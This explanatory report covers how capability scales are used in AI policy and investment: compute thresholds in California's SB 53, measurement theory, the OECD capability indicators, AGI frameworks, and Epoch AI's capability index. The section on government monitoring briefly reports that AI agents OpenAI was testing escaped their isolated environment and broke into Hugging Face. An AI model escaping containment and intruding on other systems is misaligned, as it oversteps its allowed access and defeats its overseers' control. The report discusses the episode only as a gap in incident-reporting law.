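# Using Shared AI Capability Scales in Policy, Regulation and Investment

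## What a capability scale is and who makes decisions with it

A capability scale is a shared set of levels, or a numerical axis, for placing AI systems according to what they can do. People outside the AI laboratories can use it to compare systems and act on the comparison. A legislator might use it to decide which systems a safety law should cover, and a research ministry or an investor might use it to decide where to put money. Several such scales now exist, but laws mostly rely on something easier to measure, above all the amount of computation a developer used in training.

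A company that has just finished a new general-purpose model may need to work out whether it is covered by California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted in September 2025. According to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a "frontier model" must be general in its output, adaptable to many distinct tasks, trained on a broad data set, and trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most large language models easily meet the first three conditions, so whether the law covers them depends on the amount of computation used in training. Developers of models above the threshold must notify the state of any "critical safety incident" within 15 days, according to the public broadcaster KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Developers with annual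 revenue above $500 million are classed separately as "large frontier developers" and have the heaviest duties, according to *California’s SB 53*, an explainer from the policy institute FPF.

If a rival model took slightly fewer than 10^26 operations to train but did better on every test anyone had tried, the law would leave it out while covering the weaker model. Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar complaint when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047. In a message quoted by KQED, he wrote that by focusing on the largest and most expensive models, the bill "could give the public a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses training computation to decide which models it covers.

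A regulator who wanted to draw the line by danger would need an agreed way to rank models, and none exists. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US federal policy, lists "No common measuring stick" among the main problems. American officials sort nuclear facilities into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards. The proposal would have federal agencies write similar levels for AI within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. SB 53 already imposes duties without such standards, so the proposal's claim that nothing else in regulation works without them seems too strong. But those duties do not increase with a model's danger, and a hazard scale would make that possible.

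### The basic terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. ImageNet, for example, is a collection of labelled photographs, and an image-recognition system is scored by how many it labels correctly. The *construct* is the quality that people want the benchmark to measure, here the ability to recognise objects. The score can be a poor measure of the construct. Researchers have built a variant of ImageNet from cartoons and sculptures of the same kinds of objects, and a system that does well on photographs of bears but badly on drawings of them has learned less about bears than its original score suggests.

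A *proxy* is something easier to measure that is used in place of the construct. In SB 53, for example, the number of training operations is a proxy for the power to do catastrophic harm. A *threshold* is a value at which a duty, limit or other decision takes effect, such as 10^26 operations in SB 53.

An *ordinal scale* gives an order but not the size of the steps, like a leaderboard on which one model ranks above another by an unknown margin. On an *interval scale*, equal differences in score mean equal differences in the thing measured. Degrees Celsius are an example, since going from 10 to 20 is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) gives the standard test for telling the two apart, which is how freely one can change a scale's numbers without losing information.

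On an ordinal scale, any relabelling that keeps the order is equally valid. Three models scored 1, 2 and 3 could just as well be scored 1, 2 and 10, so the scores don't show whether the second step was bigger than the first. An interval scale permits only changes of the form *ax* + *b*, with *a* above zero. Converting 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit gives 50, 68 and 86, and the two steps are still equal. Ratios are not preserved, since 30 is three times 10 but 86 is not three times 50. "Three times as much" is meaningful only on a *ratio scale*, which has a true zero and permits only multiplication by a constant. Perrier's examples of ratio scales in AI are training time, energy consumption and the number of parameters in a model, all of which describe a system's size or what went into it. His example of an interval scale is a capability score, and he calls it hypothetical.

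The claims an official can make depend on the type of scale. A yes-or-no threshold requires only a scale that ranks systems. The claim that AI progress has sped up requires an interval scale, because it compares one year's gain with another's. The claim that one system is "twice as capable" as another requires a ratio scale.

### Training, and why it supplies a proxy

Developers usually train a large language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model processes a very large amount of text and predicts, piece by piece, what comes next. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's *parameters*, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the errors. The *pretraining loss* is the error that remains on text outside the training data, and lower is better. In the second stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts questions and longer tasks, and the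 algorithm adjusts the parameters to favour whatever led to good answers or completed work.

Both stages consist of arithmetic. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and *training compute* is the total number of these operations used in training. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per parameter for each piece of text. A model with a trillion parameters (10^12) and about 17 trillion pieces of text (1.7 × 10^13) needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^26. Reinforcement learning adds to the total. Orrick notes that SB 53 counts the original run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, so a model that finishes pretraining below the law's threshold can cross it afterwards.

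### Three families of measure

For some scales, experts describe in words what a system at each level can do, then judge which level a given system belongs to. The capability indicators of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, work this way. The proposed federal hazard levels would too, though they would rate danger rather than capability. A minister can understand such descriptions, but the levels only rank systems, without measuring how far apart they are, and the ranking depends on the experts' judgement.

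Indexes, by contrast, combine results from many benchmarks into a single number, as the research group Epoch AI does in its Epoch Capabilities Index. An index can show small changes from month to month, so it is useful for following a trend. The number means little unless the reader knows which other models scored nearby.

The remaining family takes its proxies from the training process, chiefly training compute and pretraining loss. Compute figures can be compared as ratios, since 2 × 10^26 operations is twice 10^26, and a developer can estimate compute without running any tests, even before the model exists. SB 53 depends on being able to estimate it that early, because the law covers any developer that has "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, in the words FPF quotes, and nobody can run a benchmark on a model whose training has only begun. But compute measures what went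 into a model, and two developers can use the same number of operations and end up with models of quite different ability.

### Who needs what

Legislators need a yes-or-no boundary that they can write into a statute and that a company can check in advance. They have not agreed on where to put it. It is 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026).

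Regulators have to apply the boundary set by the legislature to particular companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench ineffective rules and waiting may leave the public exposed. Regulators facing this dilemma need to follow the trend in AI capabilities to see whether the boundary still falls where the legislature wanted it. That need will grow if California adopts the recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), which include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Officials would have to measure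 how much recursive self-improvement is happening in order to cap it.

Public funders mostly want to compare fields of research or countries. Investors compare companies, and also care where the legal boundary falls because it changes the costs of the firms they back. In October 2026 the technology investor David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill that would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. He said it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Because the threshold is fixed, whether his objection holds depends on how fast ordinary companies' training runs grow, which he does not estimate in his post.

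### Should governments do the measuring?

All of these users depend on whoever produces the numbers. Before any of the laws above existed, Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure AI. (Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at the AI developer Anthropic.) They pointed out that governments use inflation figures to help manage the economy but were still convening experts case by case for AI, which was too slow. They wanted governments to measure AI, meaning to gather information that reduces uncertainty, and to monitor it, meaning to repeat the same measurements to detect changes. Under their proposal, outside researchers could do much of the work, but the government should set the objectives and keep control of the core datasets and indexes.

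Whittlestone and Clark's best precedent was face recognition. In 2018 an academic project called Gender Shades found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. The following year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred such systems and found significant demographic disparities. Whittlestone and Clark wanted audits like these to run continuously, because developers keep updating their products. They also suggested uses beyond enforcement. A funder could compare the number of papers in a field with its progress on benchmarks, then consider more money for fields that progress rapidly with few papers and targeted help for problems that have many papers but little progress. For early warning, they recommended monitoring who was using large amounts of compute.

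They warned that a government might set up a measurement office whose work never quite reaches the people making decisions, so they advised starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a policy question that some department already had.

One of the paper's closing predictions is that, if governments did nothing, the gap in knowledge between companies and the state would widen until events took policymakers by surprise. Something close to this happened in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the public learned of it from the two companies. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude that state laws arguably did not require a report at all, because three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual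 harm. The episode supports the case for giving governments better information, but a better capability scale would not have closed this gap in the reporting laws. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* has since called for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release, which is similar to the 2021 proposal.

### Does anyone know how to measure it?

Whittlestone and Clark largely assumed that usable measures existed or that governments could pay for new ones. Perrier is less sure, arguing that AI evaluation has produced many tests but no theory of measurement to connect them, so results from different groups often cannot be compared.

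A number can represent capability only if there is a function φ such that φ(A) ≥ φ(B) exactly when system A is at least as capable as system B. This requires the relation "at least as capable as" to be complete, so that any two systems can be ranked, and transitive, so that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. AI systems may violate both conditions. For example, if model A scores 90 on programming and 50 on medicine, while model B scores 60 and 70, neither is better at both. A simple average puts A ahead, 70 to 65, but counting medicine double puts B ahead, by about 67 to 63. Averaging always produces a ranking, but in this case the order depends on the weights chosen.

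Capability also cannot be observed directly. A benchmark result is only what Perrier calls an instrument indication, and a statistical model has to infer the underlying trait from it. Systems change with further training, and they may do well in one setting and badly in another. To address these problems, he proposes combining three existing traditions: the mathematics of representation just described, the calibration practices of physical measurement, and psychometrics, the branch of psychology that infers traits such as intelligence from answers to test questions.

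Perrier sets out a programme but does not build a working scale. He shows that a single scale of capability might not exist, but not that it is impossible. In the meantime, regulators could use his definition of "at least as capable", which is relative to a chosen set of tasks. An agency that ranks models by how well they find software vulnerabilities has a fair chance of getting a consistent order, whereas ranking them by general capability relies on much stronger assumptions.

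### From tasks to a decision, and back

Using a capability measure to make a decision involves several choices. Someone picks the tasks and a rule for turning performance into a score. Someone else places the scores of different models on a common scale, a legislature or agency sets a threshold on that scale, and a decision follows for every model above it. An error in an early step affects the later ones, so even a perfectly drafted threshold cannot correct for a score based on the wrong tasks. A compute threshold is based on the computation used to train a model instead of on tasks and scores, so it is easy to apply but can miss a strong model that took little computation to train.

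The companies being measured then react. Whittlestone and Clark counted on this when they proposed that governments publish rankings so that developers would compete to improve. They noted that IBM updated its face-recognition system in direct response to Gender Shades, and in that case both the score and the ability it measured improved. But a developer can also raise its score without improving the underlying ability, by training on tasks that resemble the test. Where a law applies only above 10^26 training operations, a developer can avoid it by stopping just short of that threshold, with a model that is hardly any weaker.

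## Scales that describe capability levels in words

The OECD wrote its AI Capability Indicators to help with questions such as an education ministry's about what schools should still teach. A compute threshold, which helps a company find out whether a law covers its model, can't answer such questions. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*, published in June 2025, sets out nine scales, each covering one human ability: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, each described in a paragraph of fairly ordinary English. The OECD calls the set a beta version and has asked researchers and officials for corrections.

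The OECD also runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds. *From PISA to AI*, an OECD post that accompanied the release of the indicators, complains that outsiders cannot interpret existing AI tests as they can a school result. It gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which scored 0.893 on a benchmark called MMLU-Pro. Nobody can tell from that score whether AI could manage a rowdy classroom or negotiate a contract.

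### How the experts wrote and rated the levels

According to the OECD, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales over five years, and another 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. For each ability, the experts picked out dimensions along which tasks get harder for machines. The language scale has six, including the number of languages a system covers and its ability to reason about what it knows. The experts then described five levels of increasing difficulty. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as keyword search, and level 5 means reproducing every aspect of the human ability.

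To rate current AI, the experts looked for the highest level at which any system performed robustly and reliably. They used formal tests where these existed and their own judgement elsewhere, so some ratings have much more evidence behind them than others. For vision, the OECD experts sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600. Half performed at level 2, three reached level 4 and none reached level 5. They also divided vision into 32 component capabilities and collected judgements about these from the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT, which was also one of the systems being rated on other scales. For creativity, they had no comprehensive benchmark and relied on examples of well-known systems. For knowledge, learning and memory, the author based the rating mainly on how systems are designed. Vision and creativity were both rated at level 3, so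 the ratings alone do not show how different the methods behind them were.

### What separates one level from the next

On the OECD's problem-solving scale, AI at level 2 can solve problems in mathematics, science, medicine or engineering "where the problem is described using conventional domain abstractions". At level 3, it can solve problems in the same fields where "the problem is described in everyday terms".

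Suppose a pharmacologist asks when a drug with a half-life of six hours will fall from 80 milligrams per litre to 10. The amount has to halve three times, which takes 18 hours. This is a level 2 problem because the question already uses the concepts needed to solve it. Now suppose a nurse writes that a patient had the drug at 8 a.m., that the blood reading was 80 then, 40 by 2 p.m. and 20 by 8 p.m., and that the next dose can wait until the reading is down to 10. The arithmetic is the same, and the answer is 2 a.m., but the system has to work out for itself that this is a half-life problem, and that step belongs to level 3.

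Performance on word problems like those in standardised exams is therefore the natural evidence for moving a system from level 2 to level 3. The authors identified five to ten AI benchmarks for each level of this scale. In 2024, language models could already take in problems written in everyday language, but the experts did not give them level 3. The OECD explains that hallucinations, the false statements that models produce as if they were true, made them too brittle, and that the experts thought this was still true of the preview version of o1. To move up, a system would have to get such problems right consistently, across fields and changes of wording, rather than just achieve a higher best score. The level descriptions contain no pass mark, so two panels could give different ratings based on the same error rate.

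The OECD's rule for awarding a level is also unsettled. In its overview of the ratings, the OECD requires a system to have "most aspects" of the capability described. In its chapter on method, it writes that AI at a given level can simulate "all aspects" of the capability, though any particular system may lack some. The difference affects the rating of language models. The experts put them at the boundary between levels 2 and 3 in language and rounded up, because the models had most of what level 3 requires despite weak analytical reasoning. A rule that required everything in the description would have kept them at level 2.

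### The ratings of November 2024

The ratings published in 2025 describe the best systems of November 2024, so they are now a historical record. The table lists each rating, the systems the experts had in mind, and the main obstacle to reaching the next level.

| Ability | Level | Leading systems | Main obstacle to the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o | Weak reasoning, hallucination, no learning during use |
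| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; social robots such as Sony's AIBO | Limited social perception in language models; basic problem solving in robots |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic planners and model checkers | Language models handle everyday wording but are brittle |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, Google's game-playing system | Little self-assessment or intention |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models | Difficulty with unfamiliar information and with judging their own knowledge |
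| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models | No steady learning from interaction with the world |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems | Large changes in lighting and objects; no improvement from self-feedback |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in factories | Cluttered and changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots, industrial automation | Multi-step tasks and work alongside people |

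The OECD rates AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale, and acknowledges that this is an indirect consequence of how it built the scales. The experts put what AI had already achieved into the lower levels and what remained into the upper ones, so AI at the time was bound to be rated near the middle. Level 3 out of 5 means that AI had achieved about half of the steps the experts chose to describe when they wrote the scale, though a reader could easily take it to mean that AI was a little over halfway to human ability.

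The OECD left reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 for the next edition and promised to update the scales in early 2026. The project's web page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, lists publications up to 26 May 2026 but no revised ratings. The OECD has instead published a study that applies the scales to jobs and a technical report in which it responds to early feedback and includes a draft tenth scale, for consciousness, that it had left out of the beta release.

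### Matching AI levels to occupations

The OECD team planned the work on jobs from the start. In 2025 it proposed asking people who know an occupation what level the occupation requires on each of the nine scales. It would then use statistical methods and AI tools to extend those answers to the roughly 900 occupations in O*NET, a US database of what jobs involve. Finally, it would compare each requirement with the current level of AI.

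As an illustration, the OECD considered one part of a teacher's job, adapting lessons to the needs of different students. It tentatively judged that this requires level 5 in language and social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. AI is at level 3 in language and level 2 in the other two, so it falls short by two levels in language and problem solving and three in social interaction.

In *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026), the OECD turned such comparisons into an AI Capability Gap index. A low value means that current AI is close to what the occupation demands. The reported figures suggest that the index adds up the shortfalls over the nine scales and counts a scale as zero where AI already meets the requirement:

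gap = Σ max(0, level the job requires − level AI has reached)

AI is rated at level 2 or 3 on every scale, so it can fall short of a job's requirements by at most three levels on any one scale. Yet some groups of occupations score about 6 on the index. Those scores are too high to be an average over the nine scales, so they must be some kind of total. If the index uses the 2024 ratings, a job that needed level 5 on every scale would score 23.

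Office and administrative support has the smallest gap with current AI of any major occupational group, at 0.8, according to Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*. Production work follows at 2.0, food preparation and serving at 2.5 and sales at 2.6. Billing clerks, file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and data entry keyers score at or near zero. The largest gaps are in community and social services, at 6.4, and legal and teaching occupations, both at 5.8. The individual jobs furthest from current AI include firefighters, psychiatrists, judges and chief executives.

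Wealth Professional goes further than the OECD when it introduces these results as a list of the workers who face "the most immediate displacement risk". Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that the index measures potential exposure and does not predict automation or job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation, how firms organise work and what people want machines to do. *Workers exposure to AI*, a research brief, notes that all indexes of this kind capture what is technically possible, whether or not it would be profitable. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, which draws on 2026 surveys of employers and workers in 14 countries, finds that few firms so far say AI has played a major role in cutting staff, although the risk appears larger for early-career and low-skilled workers.

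### Why the totals are weaker than they look

Adding up shortfalls makes sense only if every step between levels is the same size, but an ordinal scale only ranks the levels. Suppose job X requires level 4 in both problem solving and social interaction, and AI is at level 2 in both. Job X's gap is 2 + 2 = 4. Job Y requires level 5 in social interaction and nothing else that AI lacks, so its gap is 3 and it looks closer to automation. If the OECD had numbered the top level 10 instead of 5, with the same description, job Y's gap would be 8 and job X's would still be 4, so job X would look closer. Averaging the nine ratings into one score for AI as a whole would have the same problem.

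This objection doesn't apply to a gap of exactly zero, which means that AI meets the job's requirement on every scale, however anyone numbers the levels. The finding about clerical jobs is therefore the most reliable part of the ranking, while the difference between 5.8 for lawyers and 6.4 for social workers is among the least reliable. An analyst who wanted to compare jobs in the middle could list the scales on which each job requires more than current AI can do, and call one job more exposed than another only if it demands no more on any scale and less on at least one. Many pairs of jobs would then have no ranking, which makes a league table harder to produce but is more accurate.

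A gap of zero can be misleading because no single system achieves all nine ratings. The creativity level is based on AlphaZero, the problem-solving level on symbolic planners and the language level on chatbots. A job that needs all three abilities might show no gap even though no employer could buy a system that does it. The OECD notes that narrow, low-level capabilities may be hard to combine into one general system.

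However, if the index still uses the ratings of November 2024 and AI has since gained a level on the cognitive scales, the published ranking understates how many professional jobs are exposed. Wealth Professional reports that a one-level rise in AI's cognitive capabilities would spread exposure from clerical work into computing, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. A labour ministry would do better to run the index twice, once with the old ratings and once with each cognitive rating one level higher, and plan for the difference between the results.

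### Scales for general intelligence

The OECD also offers its scales as a way to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches the full range of human mental abilities. Reaching level 5 on all nine scales is a possible benchmark for AGI. Two other frameworks focus directly on AGI and define levels quite differently.

*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) ranks AI systems by comparing them with people. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" system reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system beats everyone. The paper rates narrow systems, which do one kind of task, separately from general ones. It rates AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins,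 as superhuman but narrow, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but only emerging. Morris and colleagues assigned these ratings themselves, as illustrations, and left the choice of tests to later work.

The OECD objects that this approach relies on abstract, hard-to-measure descriptions of human ability, such as DeepMind's requirement that a superhuman system "outperforms 100% of humans". The criticism is fair, since nobody has a list of all the tasks or a sample of all the humans, but the OECD's own top level requires AI to reproduce all aspects of a human ability, which is no easier to test. One advantage of percentiles is that anyone can check a rating by testing people and machines side by side, once someone has chosen the tasks and the comparison group. The OECD admits that some of its own scales compare AI with average people and others with experts.

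*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) replaces levels with a percentage. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper tests AI systems in ten domains, including mathematical ability, long-term memory storage and visual processing, and each domain counts for a tenth of the total score. The domains come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a standard psychometric model of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 somewhat under 60%, with almost nothing for storing new long-term memories.

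This procedure is much easier for outsiders to repeat than an expert panel's verdict, but the same total can describe very different systems. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in memory would score 90%, as would one that scored 90% in every domain, but only the first would lose everything it learned on the job by the next day. Which of two systems ranks higher can also depend on the choice to weight all domains equally, as it did with programming and medicine in the previous section. The ten separate scores are more useful to an employer or a ministry than the total.

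### Whether human abilities are the right categories

All three frameworks use human performance as their reference point, but AI abilities do not always group together as human abilities do. In 2024, language models were at level 3 on the OECD's problem-solving scale for the wording they could handle but closer to level 1 for the kinds of problems they could solve, a difference that a single rating cannot show. On the social interaction scale, ChatGPT and the robot dog AIBO are both at level 2, although their strengths are almost opposite. ChatGPT has good social memory but no body, while AIBO has a body but very basic problem-solving ability. Their shared rating would not help a care home choose between them.

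Hallucination is also hard to place, because it is a weakness of language models with no obvious place among human abilities. The OECD acknowledges that its scales address the problem at different levels. The knowledge scale treats hallucination as solved at level 5, while the metacognition scale puts critical evaluation of one's own knowledge at level 3. The OECD says future versions may need to reconcile the two.

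The order of the levels can also mislead readers. On the metacognition scale, the example for level 5 is an assistant that has to find a computer file whose name refers to an eclipse, or something similar, and email it to a colleague. The example for level 1 is a robot that has to cook vichyssoise for lactose-intolerant guests and say how long it will take. Software agents now routinely run errands like the first, while cooking an adapted soup in an ordinary kitchen is much harder for a robot. The levels are based on how much self-monitoring each task demands, so the soup may well belong at level 1, but an official who used the examples to predict what AI will manage first would get the order backwards.

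The OECD replies that its indicators are meant for questions about work and education, and that jobs consist of demands on human abilities, however a machine meets those demands. This is a good argument for those questions, but it is weaker for safety regulation, where the important capabilities may be ones like finding flaws in software, which draw on several of the nine scales and have no scale of their own. The OECD accepts a related limit when it calls the indicators too broad for evaluating specific AI applications.

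### Whether words last longer than tests

The strongest argument for describing levels in words is that the descriptions can outlive any one benchmark. Leading models eventually score so high on a test that it no longer distinguishes them, and researchers then need a new one. A description such as "can solve medical problems described in everyday terms" still makes sense after the test is replaced, and a minister can understand it without help. The OECD adds that human abilities are relatively fixed over time, so a scale that refers to them should stay informative until AI surpasses the full human range. Worded levels of driving automation have already proved durable enough for legislators to borrow them.

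Durable wording can still be interpreted too broadly. To show what AI at level 3, the middle of the problem-solving scale, might do, the OECD describes an imaginary epidemic in which AI systems spot the outbreak in scattered data, run experiments in dozens of robotic laboratories, propose a treatment and help to design a vaccine. But the description of level 3 is about exam-style word problems and social questions that somebody has already spelled out, and the ability to recognise which problems need solving appears only at level 4. If the same level can cover solving a word problem and helping to design a vaccine, two officials could agree that AI has reached it while having very different abilities in mind.

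The ratings also go out of date much faster than the descriptions. The OECD's assessment was already about seven months old when it was published in June 2025. The organisation's plans for faster updates include an online repository where researchers can submit test results, and an expert panel, modelled on the University of Chicago's panel of economists, that would answer survey questions every month. The monthly answers would help most with abilities that have few good tests, such as creativity and social interaction. For language and vision, which have plenty of tests, the OECD could announce in advance which results would move a system up a level, so that new models could be rated without waiting for the experts to meet.

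## Indexes that combine many benchmarks into one number

Epoch AI uses a statistical program, rather than a panel of experts, to place a new model on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The model must have scores on at least four benchmarks. The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Its authors worked at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and DeepMind funded the research.

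No single benchmark can track AI progress over many years. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although the second was much more capable. Its later models o1 and o3 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Each test can distinguish between models only within a limited range of ability, so a long record of progress has to combine many tests.

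### How the index turns test scores into capability

The method predicts the score of model m on benchmark b with one formula:

expected score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both measured on the same scale. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point. In *item response theory*, examiners use the same kind of formula to compare students who took different exams.

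Suppose a benchmark has difficulty 1 and slope 1.5. A model with capability 2 is one unit above that difficulty, so its expected score is σ(1.5 × 1), or about 82%. The table gives the scores of three models on this benchmark and on a harder one with the same slope.

| Capability | Benchmark of difficulty 1 | Benchmark of difficulty 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 5% |
| 3 | 95% | 18% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 82% |

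The gap in capability between the second and third models is twice the gap between the first and second. But on the easy benchmark, the second and third models score less than 5 percentage points apart, while the first and second score 13 points apart. The harder benchmark clearly separates the second and third models, but the two weaker models score barely above zero on it.

Slopes differ a great deal between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. So ARC-AGI is better at telling similar models apart, but it is useful over a narrower range.

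### Linking models that never took the same test

In a hypothetical example, model A took only an easy benchmark and scored 73%, while model C took only a hard one and scored 50%. Their scores can't be compared directly, but model B took both benchmarks and scored 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes a slope of 1 for both benchmarks.

B's score of 88% on the easy benchmark puts it 2 units above that benchmark's difficulty, because σ(2) is 0.88. Its score of 27% on the hard benchmark puts it 1 unit below that one, so the hard benchmark is 3 units harder than the easy one. C scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, 3 units above the easy one. A's 73% on the easy benchmark puts it 1 unit above that benchmark. C is therefore 2 units more capable than A, and would be expected to score about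 95% on the easy benchmark, which it never took.

Real data need many such links, because scores are noisy and the slopes are also unknown. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, covering only about a fifth of the possible combinations. A program starts with the same capability for every model and the same difficulty and slope for every benchmark. It then adjusts all the values together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. The program does not use release dates or training compute, so the steady rise in capability it finds comes from the test results alone.

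Some scores need correction before they are combined. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing earns 25%. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* says that Epoch rescales such tests so that guessing counts as zero, which turns a raw score of 62.5% into 50%. Epoch also raises scores on benchmarks with a known share of faulty questions, so that a perfect model could reach 100%.

### Two models fix the units

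The formula does not set the scale's zero or the size of its unit, so somebody has to choose them. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between the two. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged.

Ho and colleagues set their scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI sets the scale of its public index, the ECI, by fixing the scores of two models, much as the Celsius scale was based on the freezing and boiling points of water. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. These models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 ECI points.

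The zero is arbitrary, so a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130. The program recalculates every score whenever new results arrive, so an old model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested the model.

A single number does not show which subjects a model is unusually good or bad at. When Ho and colleagues compared predicted and actual scores, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a programming benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that asks where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* addresses this with separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks for the cybersecurity index because the general index contains almost none on that subject.

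### The trend and the length of a lead

Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the best models at each date, and found that the lines fitted best when they met at April 2024. The best score rose by 0.352 units a year (about 8 ECI points) before then and by 0.689 units a year (about 16 points) afterwards. A separate analysis by Epoch AI, with models up to December 2025, also dates the change to April 2024 and estimates the acceleration at 90%, so about 15 points a year is a fair summary of the recent pace.

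The speed-up roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024. Since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 for models without this feature. Extending the earlier trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's scores. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the latest record, 174, in November 2026. At 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150, the record would have been about 168 by then. They caution that the new score is only one data point.

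A monitoring office could use the index to detect when AI progress speeds up. Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled, and their method usually detected the change within two or three months. But it also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in data that had none. A detection is therefore a reason to look at other evidence, but it is too weak to trigger a legal duty by itself.

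A lead in points also translates into time. Fable 5.2 is 5 points ahead of the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 15 points a year, that lead equals 4 months of progress (5 ÷ 15 × 12). At the slower pace before April 2024, it would equal more than 7 months.

Another way to measure a lead is to look up when any model first reached the follower's score. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Epoch AI scored it at 157.3. The leading model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5. That gap of about 5 points equals 4.4 months at 14 points a year. The first model to score above 157.3 was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, a little over four months before Kimi K3. The two methods give similar results here, but the lead is uncertain because Kimi K3's score has a 90% range of 154.7 to 159.7. Looking up both ends of that range gives a lead of just under three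 months to seven months.

These leads are based on release dates, so they don't account for unreleased models. They may also understate the real gap. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune them more aggressively to benchmarks.

### The revision of November 2026

Until November 2026, Epoch AI looked for the single set of values that best fitted the scores, and estimated the error ranges separately. It now uses a Bayesian method, which produces a probability distribution for each model's capability. The program draws thousands of sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, and sets that fit the data well are drawn more often. A model's published score is the average over these draws, and its 90% range runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

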